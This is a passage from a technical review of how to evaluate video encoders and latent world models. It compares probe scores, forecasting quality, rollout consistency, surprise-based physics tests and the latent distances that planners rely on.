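To check that sampling mattered, Walker and colleagues trained single-answer regressors on two of the encoders, 4DS-e and WALT. Regression had the better average score in six of the eight combinations of encoder and task, while diffusion had the lower Fréchet distance in six. On depth with 4DS-e, for example, diffusion had a slightly higher average error than regression (0.194 vs. 0.188) but a lower Fréchet distance (533 vs. 694). The two methods practically tied on distance for depth and boxes with WALT.

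### Reading the present and forecasting

Each cell in the table gives the readout's score on real latents, followed by the score of the best of ten forecasts. Lower is better for depth, and higher is better for everything else. Pixel scores are in decibels, and scores for points and boxes run from 0 to 1. A forecast can score better than the readout on real latents because the best of the ten is chosen using the correct answer.

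| Encoder | What it learned from | Pixels | Depth error | Point tracks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4DS-e | video with hidden parts | 32.3 / 22.0 | 0.086 / 0.096 | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.66 |
| 4DS-h | video with hidden parts | 31.2 / 22.7 | 0.116 / 0.107 | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| WALT | generating video | 29.0 / 22.6 | 0.158 / 0.138 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.58 |
| VideoMAE | video with hidden parts | 28.5 / 22.1 | 0.104 / 0.091 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
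| VideoMAEv2 | video with hidden parts | 26.4 / 20.8 | 0.107 / 0.100 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| V-JEPA | video with hidden parts | 24.4 / 21.3 | 0.132 / 0.098 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| VideoPrism | video and captions | 23.3 / 19.3 | 0.098 / 0.093 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.51 |
| DINOv2 | images | 20.0 / 17.8 | 0.089 / 0.088 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 16.5 / 14.3 | 0.144 / 0.175 | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.24 |

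Walker and colleagues describe the correlation between the two abilities as strong. Spearman's ρ, calculated from these figures, is 0.88 for pixels, 0.86 for boxes and 0.82 for depth, but only 0.44 for point tracks. Without the two image encoders, ρ falls to about −0.2 for point tracks but is still around 0.7 for the other three tasks.

With 4 billion parameters, 4DS-e is by far the largest of the video models. It gives the best results on the present in all four tasks but the best forecasts only for boxes. DINOv2 has the best depth forecasts and WALT the best point tracks. WALT also has the best pixel forecasts when it uses its own built-in ability to continue a video instead of the shared forecaster. Among the encoders that use the shared forecaster, the order at the top of the pixel ranking means little, because changing the width of the readout moved 4DS-e's best pixel score between 22.0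 and 22.6, nearly the whole gap between first place and fourth.

Point tracks give firmer evidence that features can describe the present well without forecasting well. 4DS-h nearly matches the best model at reading point tracks, with a score of 0.82, but its average forecast scores only 0.40. VideoMAE, which is of similar size, reads the tracks slightly less well, but its average forecast scores 0.60. Walker and colleagues suggest that some representations change over time in ways that are easier to model, even if others contain more of the relevant information.

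On pixels, WALT's Fréchet distance is 5.46, far lower than the 28 to 37 of the five encoders trained on video with hidden parts, DINOv2's 63 and SigLIP's 203. WALT was trained to produce realistic frames, so an advantage here is unsurprising. Little of it comes from modelling uncertainty, since even WALT's single-answer regressor gets 14.4. On depth, WALT has the lowest distance of the nine encoders (210, with the next best at 533) but the worst average error on individual clips. Its depth forecasts look right as a group but are often wrong for the particular clip. Depth forecasts from all nine encoders barely change from frame to frame, with less than a tenth of the variance over time of real depth.

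These results don't directly validate linear probes. The readouts use attention, and the tasks concern geometry and motion instead of categories, so the study doesn't test whether ImageNet accuracy predicts forecasting performance. The forecaster is also a confounder, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge, because a larger one might forecast well from latents on which a small one fails. The twelve forecast frames also cover between half a second and three seconds, in datasets with little complicated motion.

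### Are image features enough?

Walker and colleagues conclude that encoders trained on video outperform those trained on images. Two earlier projects obtained good forecasts from DINOv2, which was trained on images. In *DINO-Foresight*, Karypidis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the DINOv2 features of the next frame in a driving video from those of the previous four. In *Back to the Features*, Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did the same on a much larger scale, using a 1.1-billion-parameter predictor and about 66 million web videos. They argue that a frozen image encoder is a good basis for a world model and that the predictor supplies the knowledge of motion.

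They trained a linear segmentation probe on the features of present frames, then applied it to predicted features. The table gives the mIoU on VSPW, a video dataset of everyday scenes.

| Features and predictor | Present | 0.2 s ahead | 0.5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, new predictor | 52.8 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| DINOv2, last frame repeated | 52.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Frames from the video generator COSMOS, read through DINOv2 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 40.7 |
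| V-JEPA, its own predictor | 29.1 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The weak result in the last row is for V-JEPA, a video encoder, with its own predictor, which has 22 million parameters and exists only to train the encoder. Baldassarre and colleagues note that this predictor wasn't designed for accurate forecasts. They didn't test V-JEPA's features with the large predictor, so the comparison can't show which features are easier to forecast. Predictor size clearly matters, since enlarging the predictor from 86 million to 1.1 billion parameters, with the encoder unchanged, raised the half-second score on driving videos from 47.7 to 53.2. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP2 under the large predictor lowered that score by about half as much, though the choice of encoder mattered more on VSPW.

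The tasks differ as well. Predicting segmentation or depth at a single future moment requires knowing what will be where, but not matching points between frames. Predicting point tracks and box tracks does require matching, and DINOv2 encodes each frame separately. Both kinds of track are read out poorly from its features even without forecasting. Its box score drops by 0.06 from readout to forecasting, while V-JEPA's drops by 0.16 from a much higher start. DINOv2's features may therefore be no harder to forecast than V-JEPA's, but they make less information about movement available. Both sides found that DINOv2 does well on depth, the only task they share, though Walker and colleagues caution that their depth videos contain little motion.

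So the results are compatible. With a large predictor, image features are enough to forecast the layout of a scene half a second ahead. No one has tested whether a predictor of that size can also follow objects using image features. Baldassarre and colleagues found that all their forecasts became inaccurate as the interval approached one second.

Karypidis and colleagues compared several encoders using the same predictor, and those whose features described the present better mostly forecast better too. On segmentation half a second ahead, DINOv2 scored 59.8, the image-and-caption model EVA2-CLIP 54.5 and the segmentation model SAM 52.5, the same order as on real frames. Surface directions were an exception. SAM had a lower average error than DINOv2 on real frames (3.01° compared with 3.24°) but a higher one on forecasts (4.49° compared with 4.00°).

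### Recognising an action and anticipating the next

V-JEPA 2's developers used classification to measure both how well the model recognises actions and how well it anticipates them. For recognition, a probe names the action in a clip, such as pushing something from left to right. For anticipation, the probe sees a kitchen video clip that stops one second before the next action begins, and makes five guesses at that action from a list of 3,568. The score is how often the guesses include the right action, calculated for each action and then averaged.

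*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that recognition and anticipation scores both rise with model size. Between 300 million and 1 billion parameters, recognition on the dataset Something-Something v2 rose from 73.7% to 75.3%, and anticipation rose from 32.7% to 38.0%. A higher image resolution raised them further, to 77.3% and 39.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose too, so any of these scores would have identified the best forecaster in this family. This is weak evidence that probes can identify good forecasters, because larger models tend to be better at everything.

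ImageNet accuracy is a less reliable guide when comparing different model families. DINOv2 scores 86.1% on ImageNet, against 84.6% for the 1-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2, but recognises only 50.7% of the Something-Something actions, which are difficult to tell apart without seeing movement. The *V-JEPA 2* paper gives no anticipation score for DINOv2.

The successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), is a better test because it uses a different training recipe. The model learns to predict the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden ones. In a 300-million-parameter version, this and related changes raised the linear-probe score for segmentation from 22.2 to 41.4 but barely changed action recognition (72.8% to 72.6%). On anticipation, which means naming the next action, the new recipe scored 38.4% at 1 billion parameters, slightly below the old recipe's 39.7%. A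 2-billion-parameter model reached 40.8%. The recipe that greatly improved segmentation therefore did not improve anticipation at 1 billion parameters.

It did help with a forecast that involves location. In the Ego4D benchmark, the model receives half a second of video from a head-mounted camera and must predict which object the person will touch next, where it is, what the person will do with it and how soon. Mur-Labadia and colleagues tested image encoders with the same protocol. All scores in the table are average precision, a measure of detection quality, and a prediction must also have a roughly correct bounding box to count.

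| Encoder | Parameters | Object's name | Time to contact | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.3 billion | 28.3 | 14.4 | 5.25 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 30.6 | 14.1 | 5.44 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 33.8 | 14.2 | 5.68 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 27.2 | 16.7 | 6.02 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 billion | 28.7 | 18.1 | 6.75 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 30.9 | 20.2 | 7.71 |

From the smallest DINOv2 to DINOv3, the image encoders get steadily better at identifying the object but no better at predicting when the hand will reach it. V-JEPA 2 is worse than all of them at identifying objects but better at predicting the timing. The object is usually already in view, so identifying it is close to ordinary recognition, whereas timing depends on velocity, which a single frame doesn't show. Choosing an encoder by how well it identifies objects would favor DINOv3, even though its overall score is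 lower than V-JEPA 2's.

The probe in the kitchen test reads the output of V-JEPA 2's predictor as well as its encoder, so the test doesn't isolate the encoder's features. Some of the answers may also come from recognising the present action. In one example, the person was about to wash the sink, and the model's five guesses included "rinse sponge", which the person was already doing.

Playing a clip backwards is a more direct check on whether an encoder registers the direction of events. The frames stay the same, but a push to the right should become something like a pull to the left. Alrasheed and colleagues scored encoders by multiplying the share of changed answers that switched to the opposite action by how far the latent moved. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 also had the highest linear-probe accuracy on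 ordinary clips, and they were the only two of the four encoders to succeed in most planning episodes when each was given the same small predictor. Linear-probe accuracy was therefore a good guide to planning success in this comparison, though four models from three families can show little more than a difference between V-JEPA and the rest.

### Forecasters as classifiers

If describing the present and forecasting relied on the same features, a model trained to forecast should also classify well. In *Big Models, Small Gains*, Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this on time series such as phone motion-sensor readings and recordings of insect wingbeats. They froze two forecasting models, Reverso with 2.6 million parameters and Chronos-Bolt with 205 million, took the average or maximum of their internal features over time, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

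Jain and colleagues compared frozen forecasters with four established methods whose features involve no pretraining. MiniRocket, for instance, slides thousands of simple fixed filters over a series and records how often each one responds. They used six datasets with 1%, 10% or all of the training labels, which gave 17 usable settings. The best frozen forecaster was reliably worse than the best of the four methods in 15 settings and tied in the other two, both on recordings of brain activity. The gap ranged from about 1 percentage point on earthquake data to 17 on phone movements with 1% of the labels. The comparison should, if anything, have favored the forecasters, because their best result was chosen from six versions of their features, while the rival result was chosen from four methods.

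Learning to forecast still improved the features. On five of the six datasets, both models beat copies of themselves with random weights in every split of the data, by up to 23 points. But the random copies also did well. On the insect recordings, Reverso's random copy scored 55% to 69% accuracy, so most of the accuracy there came from the architecture.

Part of the shortfall arises because both forecasters rescale each series before processing it, which discards how large the readings were. This matters little for forecasting, since the model can scale its prediction back up afterwards, but a classifier may need the size to distinguish walking from sitting. When Jain and colleagues added basic statistics about size to the features, accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on one of the phone datasets and by 1 to 4 points on two others. On the remaining three it changed by at most 2 points, so most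 of the gap there has another cause, and fine-tuning Reverso didn't close that gap either.

The study covers only two forecasters and compares them with specialised classifiers, a demanding standard. A model can evidently forecast well even when a linear classifier achieves only mediocre accuracy on its features. A low classification score is therefore a poor reason to reject a world model.

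## Do a model's internal predictions follow the real environment?

Running a world model's predictor on recorded actions and comparing the result with what happened is a more direct way to judge the model than classification scores. *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, does this for three types of trained model and several deliberately damaged models. Probes missed large prediction errors, but some agents earned high rewards despite such errors.

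### Two ways to reach the next latent

Suppose an environment is in state s and the agent takes action a. Researchers can let the environment move and then encode the result, or they can encode the current state and let the predictor move the latent. If the model is right, both routes lead to the same latent:

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here f is the true rule that gives the next state, f̂ is the learned predictor, and r maps a state to a latent through the observation and the encoder. This condition, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call dynamics equivariance, must hold for every state and action.

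Suppose an encoder stores a pendulum's velocity in one number and twice its angle in another. If the pendulum swings from 10° to 14.5°, the predictor should change the second number from 20 to 29. If it returns 27 instead, the predicted angle is 13.5°. A probe can recover the angle exactly from the encoding of any real image by halving the second number. Fitting and testing the probe don't involve the predictor, so the probe's score can't reveal the error.

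A collapsed encoder also meets this condition, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful only if distinct states also have distinct latents. LeWM's training loss similarly combines a prediction term, which penalises violations of equivariance over one step, with SIGReg, which guards against collapse.

### Latent rollout consistency

Checking the first condition doesn't require the true state, because the encoder supplies both latents. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how well they agree after H steps. The predictor starts from the beginning of a recorded episode and receives the recorded actions, but no new images. The score compares its final latent with the one the encoder computes from the actual recording up to that step:

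LRC(H) = 1 − (sum of squared differences between predicted and encoded latents) / (sum of squared deviations of encoded latents from their mean)

Both sums run over all episodes and all latent coordinates. LRC is thus an R² for latents, written as a percentage, and a faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

A model can have a high LRC without encoding the state it is meant to track. For example, an encoder might record only the colour of the wall behind the pendulum, which differs between episodes but never changes during one. A predictor that always predicts no change would then score 100% at every horizon. A probe for the pendulum's state would fail on this latent, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report state decoding alongside LRC. Good decoding supports the second condition but doesn't prove it, since a probe can succeed on average even if a few states share a latent.

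LRC also depends on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose a latent stores position with a variance of 99 and velocity with a variance of 1. A predictor that gets every position right but always outputs the average velocity scores 99%. If the encoder multiplied the velocity by ten, its variance would be 100, and the same predictions would score about 50%. Small differences in LRC between models with different latents therefore mean little. The environments in this study are all deterministic, but in an environment with randomness, even a perfect model would score below 100%, because no prediction can match every outcome.

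### Three ways to damage a model of CartPole

In CartPole, a cart slides along a rail with a pole hanging from it. The agent has to swing the pole up and balance it by pushing the cart from side to side. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator as its world model and then added noise to one part at a time, so they knew exactly what was wrong with the model. Before every action, the planner tried 50 random action sequences in this model and carried out the first action of the best one. They tested 15 noise levels, with three runs at each.

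| Where the noise was | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, with the true state as the latent | R² stays at 1 | R² stays at 1 | falls | falls with LRC |
| Dynamics, with the state in nonlinear coordinates | poor even without noise | R² stays at 1 | falls | falls with LRC |
| Encoder, with exact dynamics | stays high | stays high | collapses | can stay high |

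The result in the first row follows partly from the design, because the latent is the true state and a probe must score 1 however bad the dynamics are. It still shows that perfect decoding does not guarantee good planning.

For the second row, the researchers passed the five numbers describing the state through a fixed nonlinear function that loses no information. The linear probe scored poorly even when the dynamics were exact, so its low score falsely indicated a problem. The nonlinear probe's score correctly showed that all the information was present, but it didn't reveal the noise that ruined the planning.

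In the third row, LRC gives the false alarm. A small error in the starting latent can grow during a rollout even if every predicted step is correct. For example, if the encoder's estimate of the pole's velocity is wrong by 5° per second, the predicted angle is off by about 5° after one second of steady motion. The noise also corrupts the encoded latents that the predictions are compared with. It affects the planner less because the planner gets a new reading before each action. LRC is sensitive to faults in both the encoder and the predictor, but it doesn't identify which is at fault or measure how much the fault matters for control.

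### Trained models and missing velocities

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider next trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on CartPole, Reacher and a pendulum swing-up task. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct its observations, and LeWM does neither. They trained one version of each model on images and another on the simulator's true state, including velocities. They trained each combination four times and computed LRC on a test set of 1,000 episodes of random actions. The original LeWM accepts only images, so they built the state version. Their image version of LeWM reached 81.5% success on Reacher, reasonably close to the published 86%.

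Rollouts from images became inaccurate faster than rollouts from the true state, and approached the accuracy of assuming that nothing moves. Results from nonlinear probes suggest that velocity was one cause. In most conditions, position errors were 0–7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets, with little difference between images and true state. Velocity errors were 3–22%, and were much larger for models trained on images. For LeWM with images, the probe read three consecutive latents, so it could use the motion between frames.

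Probes predict velocity much less accurately from a single LeWM latent. On Cube, Maes and colleagues found that the predicted and true velocities of the robot arm's joints had a correlation of only 0.10 for a linear probe and 0.39 for a nonlinear one. For the position of the arm's tip, the linear probe reached 0.99. On DINO-WM's features, the linear velocity probe reached 0.76 and the nonlinear one 0.85. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, so these probes must infer velocity from a still image. They could do this if the scripted arm in the recordings tends to move at similar speeds in similar poses, but they would fail on an arm that moved differently.

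To test whether velocity was the problem, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. In test rollouts, the models received these velocities only at the start. The table gives LRC at ten steps and velocity error, both in percent, with LeWM's reward in the last column.

| Input | DreamerV3: LRC / error | TD-MPC2: LRC / error | LeWM: LRC / error | LeWM reward |
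|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2 | 97.4 / 1 | 100.0 / 1 | 757 |
| Images, usual context | 63.8 / 10 | 29.6 / 11 | 96.7 / 10 | 151 |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9 / 8 | 80.8 / 2 | 99.6 / 1 | 178 |
| One image | not tested | 27.7 / 131 | 79.4 / 130 | 171 |
| One image and true velocities | not tested | 79.5 / 2 | 99.3 / 1 | 195 |

Providing the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2's rollouts and removed most of LeWM's remaining error. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, and its velocity error barely changed. This may be because DreamerV3 receives the velocities when it processes an observation but not when it predicts ahead.

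With one image, velocity errors were higher than those of the shuffled control, so the latents held no usable information about velocity. LeWM still had an LRC of 79.4%. Over ten steps, the cart and pole apparently don't move far enough for unknown velocities to spoil most of the prediction, so a model without velocity information can still score fairly well over a short horizon.

Velocity can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble when they had complete information. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the camera with the nonlinear function from the damage tests and varied its depth from zero to three layers. LeWM solved CartPole with zero layers or one, but failed with two or three. The error in decoded positions was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two. LeWM trained on images had an error slightly above 1% and also failed. All of these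 errors would look excellent in most reports of probe results.

### Reward without consistency

LeWM trained on images had an LRC of 96.7% at ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 for the version trained on the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute the low reward to the length of the task, since swinging the pole up takes far more than 30 steps. Their planner decoded each predicted latent into positions and angles and used those to measure the distance to the goal, so a misleading distance in latent space can't be the cause.

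Percentages close to 100 also make large differences look small. At 30 steps, LeWM scored 99.9% with the true state and 94.4% with one image and true velocities, and the corresponding rewards were 757 and 195. The unexplained share of the variance was 56 times as large in the second case, at 5.6% compared with 0.1%.

TD-MPC2 shows the opposite pattern. When trained on one image and true velocities, it had an LRC of 5.0% at 30 steps and earned a reward of 865. The version trained on the true state had an LRC of 83.4% but earned only slightly more, 878. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn a policy and a value function from rewards. The policy proposes actions and the value function estimates the reward still to come, so the agent can act well without an accurate long rollout. The policy and value function may also hold information about the future that the rollouts lack. LeWM has neither and depends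 on its predictor.

Control therefore doesn't require an accurate rollout when a trained policy and value function guide the choice of actions, so high reward is poor evidence of an accurate world model. The paper draws the stronger conclusion that none of the models it studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This fits the models trained on images, but LeWM trained on the true state is close to an exception, with an LRC of 99.9% and a reward of 757.

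### Remembered or understood

A model could also score well on consistency by recalling similar episodes from its training data. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with programs that do this. Such a program finds the recorded state most similar to the current one, predicts the state that followed it in the recording, and repeats. The researchers trained 35 models to swing up a pendulum, five for each of seven configurations.

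They scored predictions by the discrete Fréchet distance between the predicted and true paths. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. It does not penalize a prediction that follows the right path at the wrong speed. It differs from the distance between distributions that Walker and colleagues used for forecasts. Scores are scaled so that a perfect prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no motion gets 0.

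At ten steps, the default TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 and the best memorising program scored 0.28. TD-MPC2's advantage was statistically significant in six of the seven configurations. At 25 steps, the default model scored −0.01, and no configuration was reliably better than predicting no motion. TD-MPC2 had evidently learned more than a list of examples, but only enough for short forecasts.

Francisco and colleagues also changed part of the latent, as if someone had nudged the pendulum, and compared the model's response with the simulator's response to the same nudge:

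relative error = ‖model's response − simulator's response‖ / ‖simulator's response‖

A model that ignored the nudge would score 1. The default model scored 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25, so its response was usually worse than no response. The test was harsh because the pendulum was moving faster than in the training data. The result also depends on a linear map from latents to observations and on which part of the latent was changed.

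Zhang, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could decode the positions of objects, and shifting the models' internal states along the probes' directions changed their predictions in a correlated way, so these models do use the quantities that the probes find. But a model could still apply the wrong rule to the ball's position, and only a comparison with the real game, like the one Francisco and colleagues made with their simulator, would reveal that.

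In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) propose that world models tend to go wrong in long rollouts by continuing a motion without accounting for the forces that change it. They measure how far each step of a rollout departs from a simple formula for motion that ignores forces. In their experiments, this measure stayed flat while changes in friction made the policy's reward collapse, as one would expect if the rollouts took little account of friction.

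### Surprise at impossible events

In the violation-of-expectation method, developmental psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one physically impossible, and treat longer looking at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. For a world model, surprise is the distance between the latent it predicts and the latent the encoder computes from what happens next. Like LRC, this method tests the predictor, which a probe bypasses. It also requires events known to be impossible, but no labels for physical quantities.

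Maes and colleagues applied the method to LeWM on TwoRoom, PushT and Cube. Halfway through an episode, they either moved objects to random places or abruptly changed an object's colour. Moving objects raised LeWM's surprise significantly on all three tasks, while the increase after a colour change was smaller and not significant. PLDM's surprise rose significantly after both kinds of change on TwoRoom and PushT, but not consistently on Cube. DINO-WM also registered both changes on TwoRoom and PushT. It registered neither on Cube, although it plans best of the three there, so the test is a poor guide to which model plans best.

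Detecting teleportation doesn't require much knowledge of dynamics. A predictor that always predicts that the next latent will equal the current one would also produce a spike in prediction error, as long as teleportation moves the latent further than ordinary motion does.

LeWM's result also looks weaker in *Two Actions from One State* (2026), which repeats the test with 100 matched events per task and divides the surprise after teleportation by the surprise after a colour change. LeWM's ratio was 2.5 on PushT and 1.9 on Cube but only 1.3 on TwoRoom, where its surprise was about equal after both changes. A rival model, Fork-JEPA, which learns by comparing the outcomes of two actions from the same state, had ratios of 3.4, 3.0 and 7.5 on the same tasks. Some colour changes differed from the original ones. On PushT, for example, the repeat recoloured the goal region instead of the block.

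Such ratios also depend on which colours the experimenters choose. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) kept the simulator's state fixed in PushT and matched the size of the colour change in the image, and LeWM's error still varied with the colour. The paper adds that real objects don't suddenly turn from blue to red, so high surprise after an abrupt colour change is not necessarily a mistake. Using the new colour for the whole episode avoids this problem and tests only whether appearance affects the score.

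### Physics in videos

The best-known results of this kind concern V-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of videos and receives no actions. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, showed it pairs of videos that matched except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They calculated surprise as

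surprise = ‖ẑ − z‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and encoded latents of the coming frames. They then averaged it over the video. V-JEPA is right about a pair if the impossible video has the higher average, so guessing gives 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Some of these tests require more than detecting a jump, because a predictor must retain a hidden object in some form to expect it to reappear. On GRASP's tests where an object loses its support but doesn't fall, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98%, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It was not significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on objects passing through each other. Both depend on how objects interact, which matters a great deal for a robot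 pushing a block.

Later tests gave much lower scores. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic scenes, with moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. On its held-out videos, V-JEPA scored 54.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, while people scored 92.4%. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, using a context of two frames for every property. Garrido and colleagues had picked the best context length for each property, which favours the model. But they also report that a fixed context of two frames lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly, so the two papers conflict and the reason is unclear.

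V-JEPA might also be reacting to unusual motion in the image instead of broken physics, because a teleporting object produces both. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated the two by flipping videos or playing them backwards, which preserves the motion statistics. A left-right flip leaves the physics possible, but an up-down flip makes objects fall upwards, and reversal can break the laws of momentum. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise correctly rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its surprise rose for mirrored videos instead. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises the related concern that averaging surprise over a whole scene can't show whether it comes from the impossible event or from something else in the picture.

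Despite these doubts, one of Garrido and colleagues' comparisons suggests that classification accuracy can overstate how much a change in training harms a model's ability to detect impossible events. V-JEPA normally trains by predicting large hidden blocks of a video. Hiding small random patches instead lowered its accuracy on video classification by about 20 percentage points on average, but lowered its score on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can detect impossible events, by only about 5.

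## Why can planning fail when the full state can be decoded?

A linear probe does not measure the latent distances that LeWM's planner uses to rank action sequences. Rescaling the latents can therefore change which sequence the planner picks without changing the probe's score.

### A change that a probe cannot detect

Suppose a linear probe predicts the state from a latent z as Wz + b. Now multiply every latent by an invertible matrix A, so that z′ = Az. A probe with weights WA⁻¹ makes the same predictions as before:

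WA⁻¹z′ + b = WA⁻¹Az + b = Wz + b

Ordinary least squares finds these weights when someone refits the probe, so R² stays the same. (A ridge penalty can lower it slightly, because reading a quantity stored on a small scale takes large weights.) The squared distance between two latents, however, becomes

‖Az₁ − Az₂‖² = (z₁ − z₂)ᵀAᵀA(z₁ − z₂)

A rotation preserves all distances, and uniform scaling multiplies them by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking of plans. Any other A stretches some directions more than others and can reverse the order of two plans.

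In the following example, the state has two coordinates, and the latent is the state with its first coordinate multiplied by ten. Costs are unsquared distances to the goal, which give the same order as squared distances.

| | Error in the state | Real cost | Error in the latent | Latent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | (3.0, 0.1) | 3.00 |
| Plan 2 | (0.1, 1.0) | 1.00 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 |

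A linear probe recovers the state perfectly by dividing the first coordinate by ten, but the planner still chooses plan 2, which ends about three times as far from the goal.

Checking the dynamics doesn't reveal the problem either. If a predictor f̂ is exact for the original latents, then A f̂(A⁻¹z′, a) is exact for the stretched ones. The stretched model therefore meets both of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's conditions for a faithful model and has a perfect LRC, but its planner still picks the wrong plan. The planner could avoid the mistake by decoding both latents and comparing the decoded states. However, fitting the decoder requires labelled states, which LeWM doesn't use in training.

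### How little the state can count

A latent usually has far more coordinates than the state, and the extra ones add to every distance between latents. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) calls a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its metric leverage. For two independently drawn latents, this equals twice the variance along that direction. A probe can compensate for low variance with a large weight, but the distance has no adjustable weights, so a low-variance direction contributes little to it even if it encodes part of the state.

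They prove that the state can be perfectly decodable and have almost no influence on distance. In their construction, d_q of the latent's d_z coordinates hold the state, shrunk by a factor α, and the others hold unrelated random numbers with variance 1. A linear decoder recovers the state exactly by dividing by α. The correlation between squared distances in the latent and in the state is

ρ = (1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴ d_q))^(−½)

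With two state coordinates, two unrelated ones and α = 0.1, the correlation is 0.01.

LeWM's regulariser, SIGReg, pushes every direction towards the same variance, which corresponds to α = 1. Equal variance isn't enough if the state occupies only a few directions. For a state of five numbers in a 192-dimensional latent, the formula gives √(5/192), or about 0.16. This figure is only an illustration, because a real encoder's other coordinates also depend partly on the state.

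Hu and colleagues measured the relationship in trained models. They ranked pairs of frames from held-out recordings by latent distance and by distance in the task-relevant state, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, ρ. The table compares ρ with planning success. The fifth task, PointMaze, is a navigation task. The success rates are lower than the published ones because they are averages over five search budgets, some of them small.

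| Task | ρ, LeWM | ρ, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM (%) | Success, DINO-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 62.5 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 90.4 |

Probes recovered most of the state accurately from both models, so LeWM's low correlations don't come from missing information. But these correlations don't reliably predict which model plans better. DINO-WM's distances follow the state much more closely on four tasks, but it plans better on only one of them. On PushT, DINO-WM's rollouts also had about eight times LeWM's relative error, and a good distance measure is of limited use when the predicted end point is wrong.

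Changing the distances within one architecture gives cleaner evidence. Hu and colleagues did this with SCALE, which adds a term to LeWM's loss that rewards correlation between latent distances and state distances. SCALE needs the simulator's state during training but not during planning. As a control, they used the same state labels to train a small network to decode the state from the latent, which makes the state easier to recover without directly shaping the distances.

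| Change in success (percentage points) | PushT | Reacher | Cube | TwoRoom | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances trained to match the state | +4.4 | +2.6 | +6.5 | +10.2 | +2.5 |
| State trained to be decodable | +5.2 | +1.2 | +4.1 | +0.8 | −2.2 |

Training the distances helped on all five tasks and did better than the control on all but PushT. On PushT, the control improved planning even though it left the match between latent and state distances near LeWM's level, so that match can't be the only thing that affects planning. Each figure comes from two training runs.

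### Ranking plans correctly

A planner only has to rank its candidate plans correctly, which is less demanding than matching distances between arbitrary frames. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. A latent has information sufficiency for a quantity if a probe can predict it with an error below a chosen threshold. A latent has decision-metric alignment if, for any two candidate plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost.

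They derive a condition that guarantees the right order, using two assumptions. The first is that every rollout ends within a distance ε of the latent that the encoder would give the true end state. The second is that the encoder multiplies the distance between an end state and the goal by a factor of at least μ and at most L. It follows that

μ × real cost − ε ≤ latent cost ≤ L × real cost + ε

If plan i has a real cost of cᵢ and plan j a higher one of cⱼ, the planner is certain to rank them correctly when

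μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2ε

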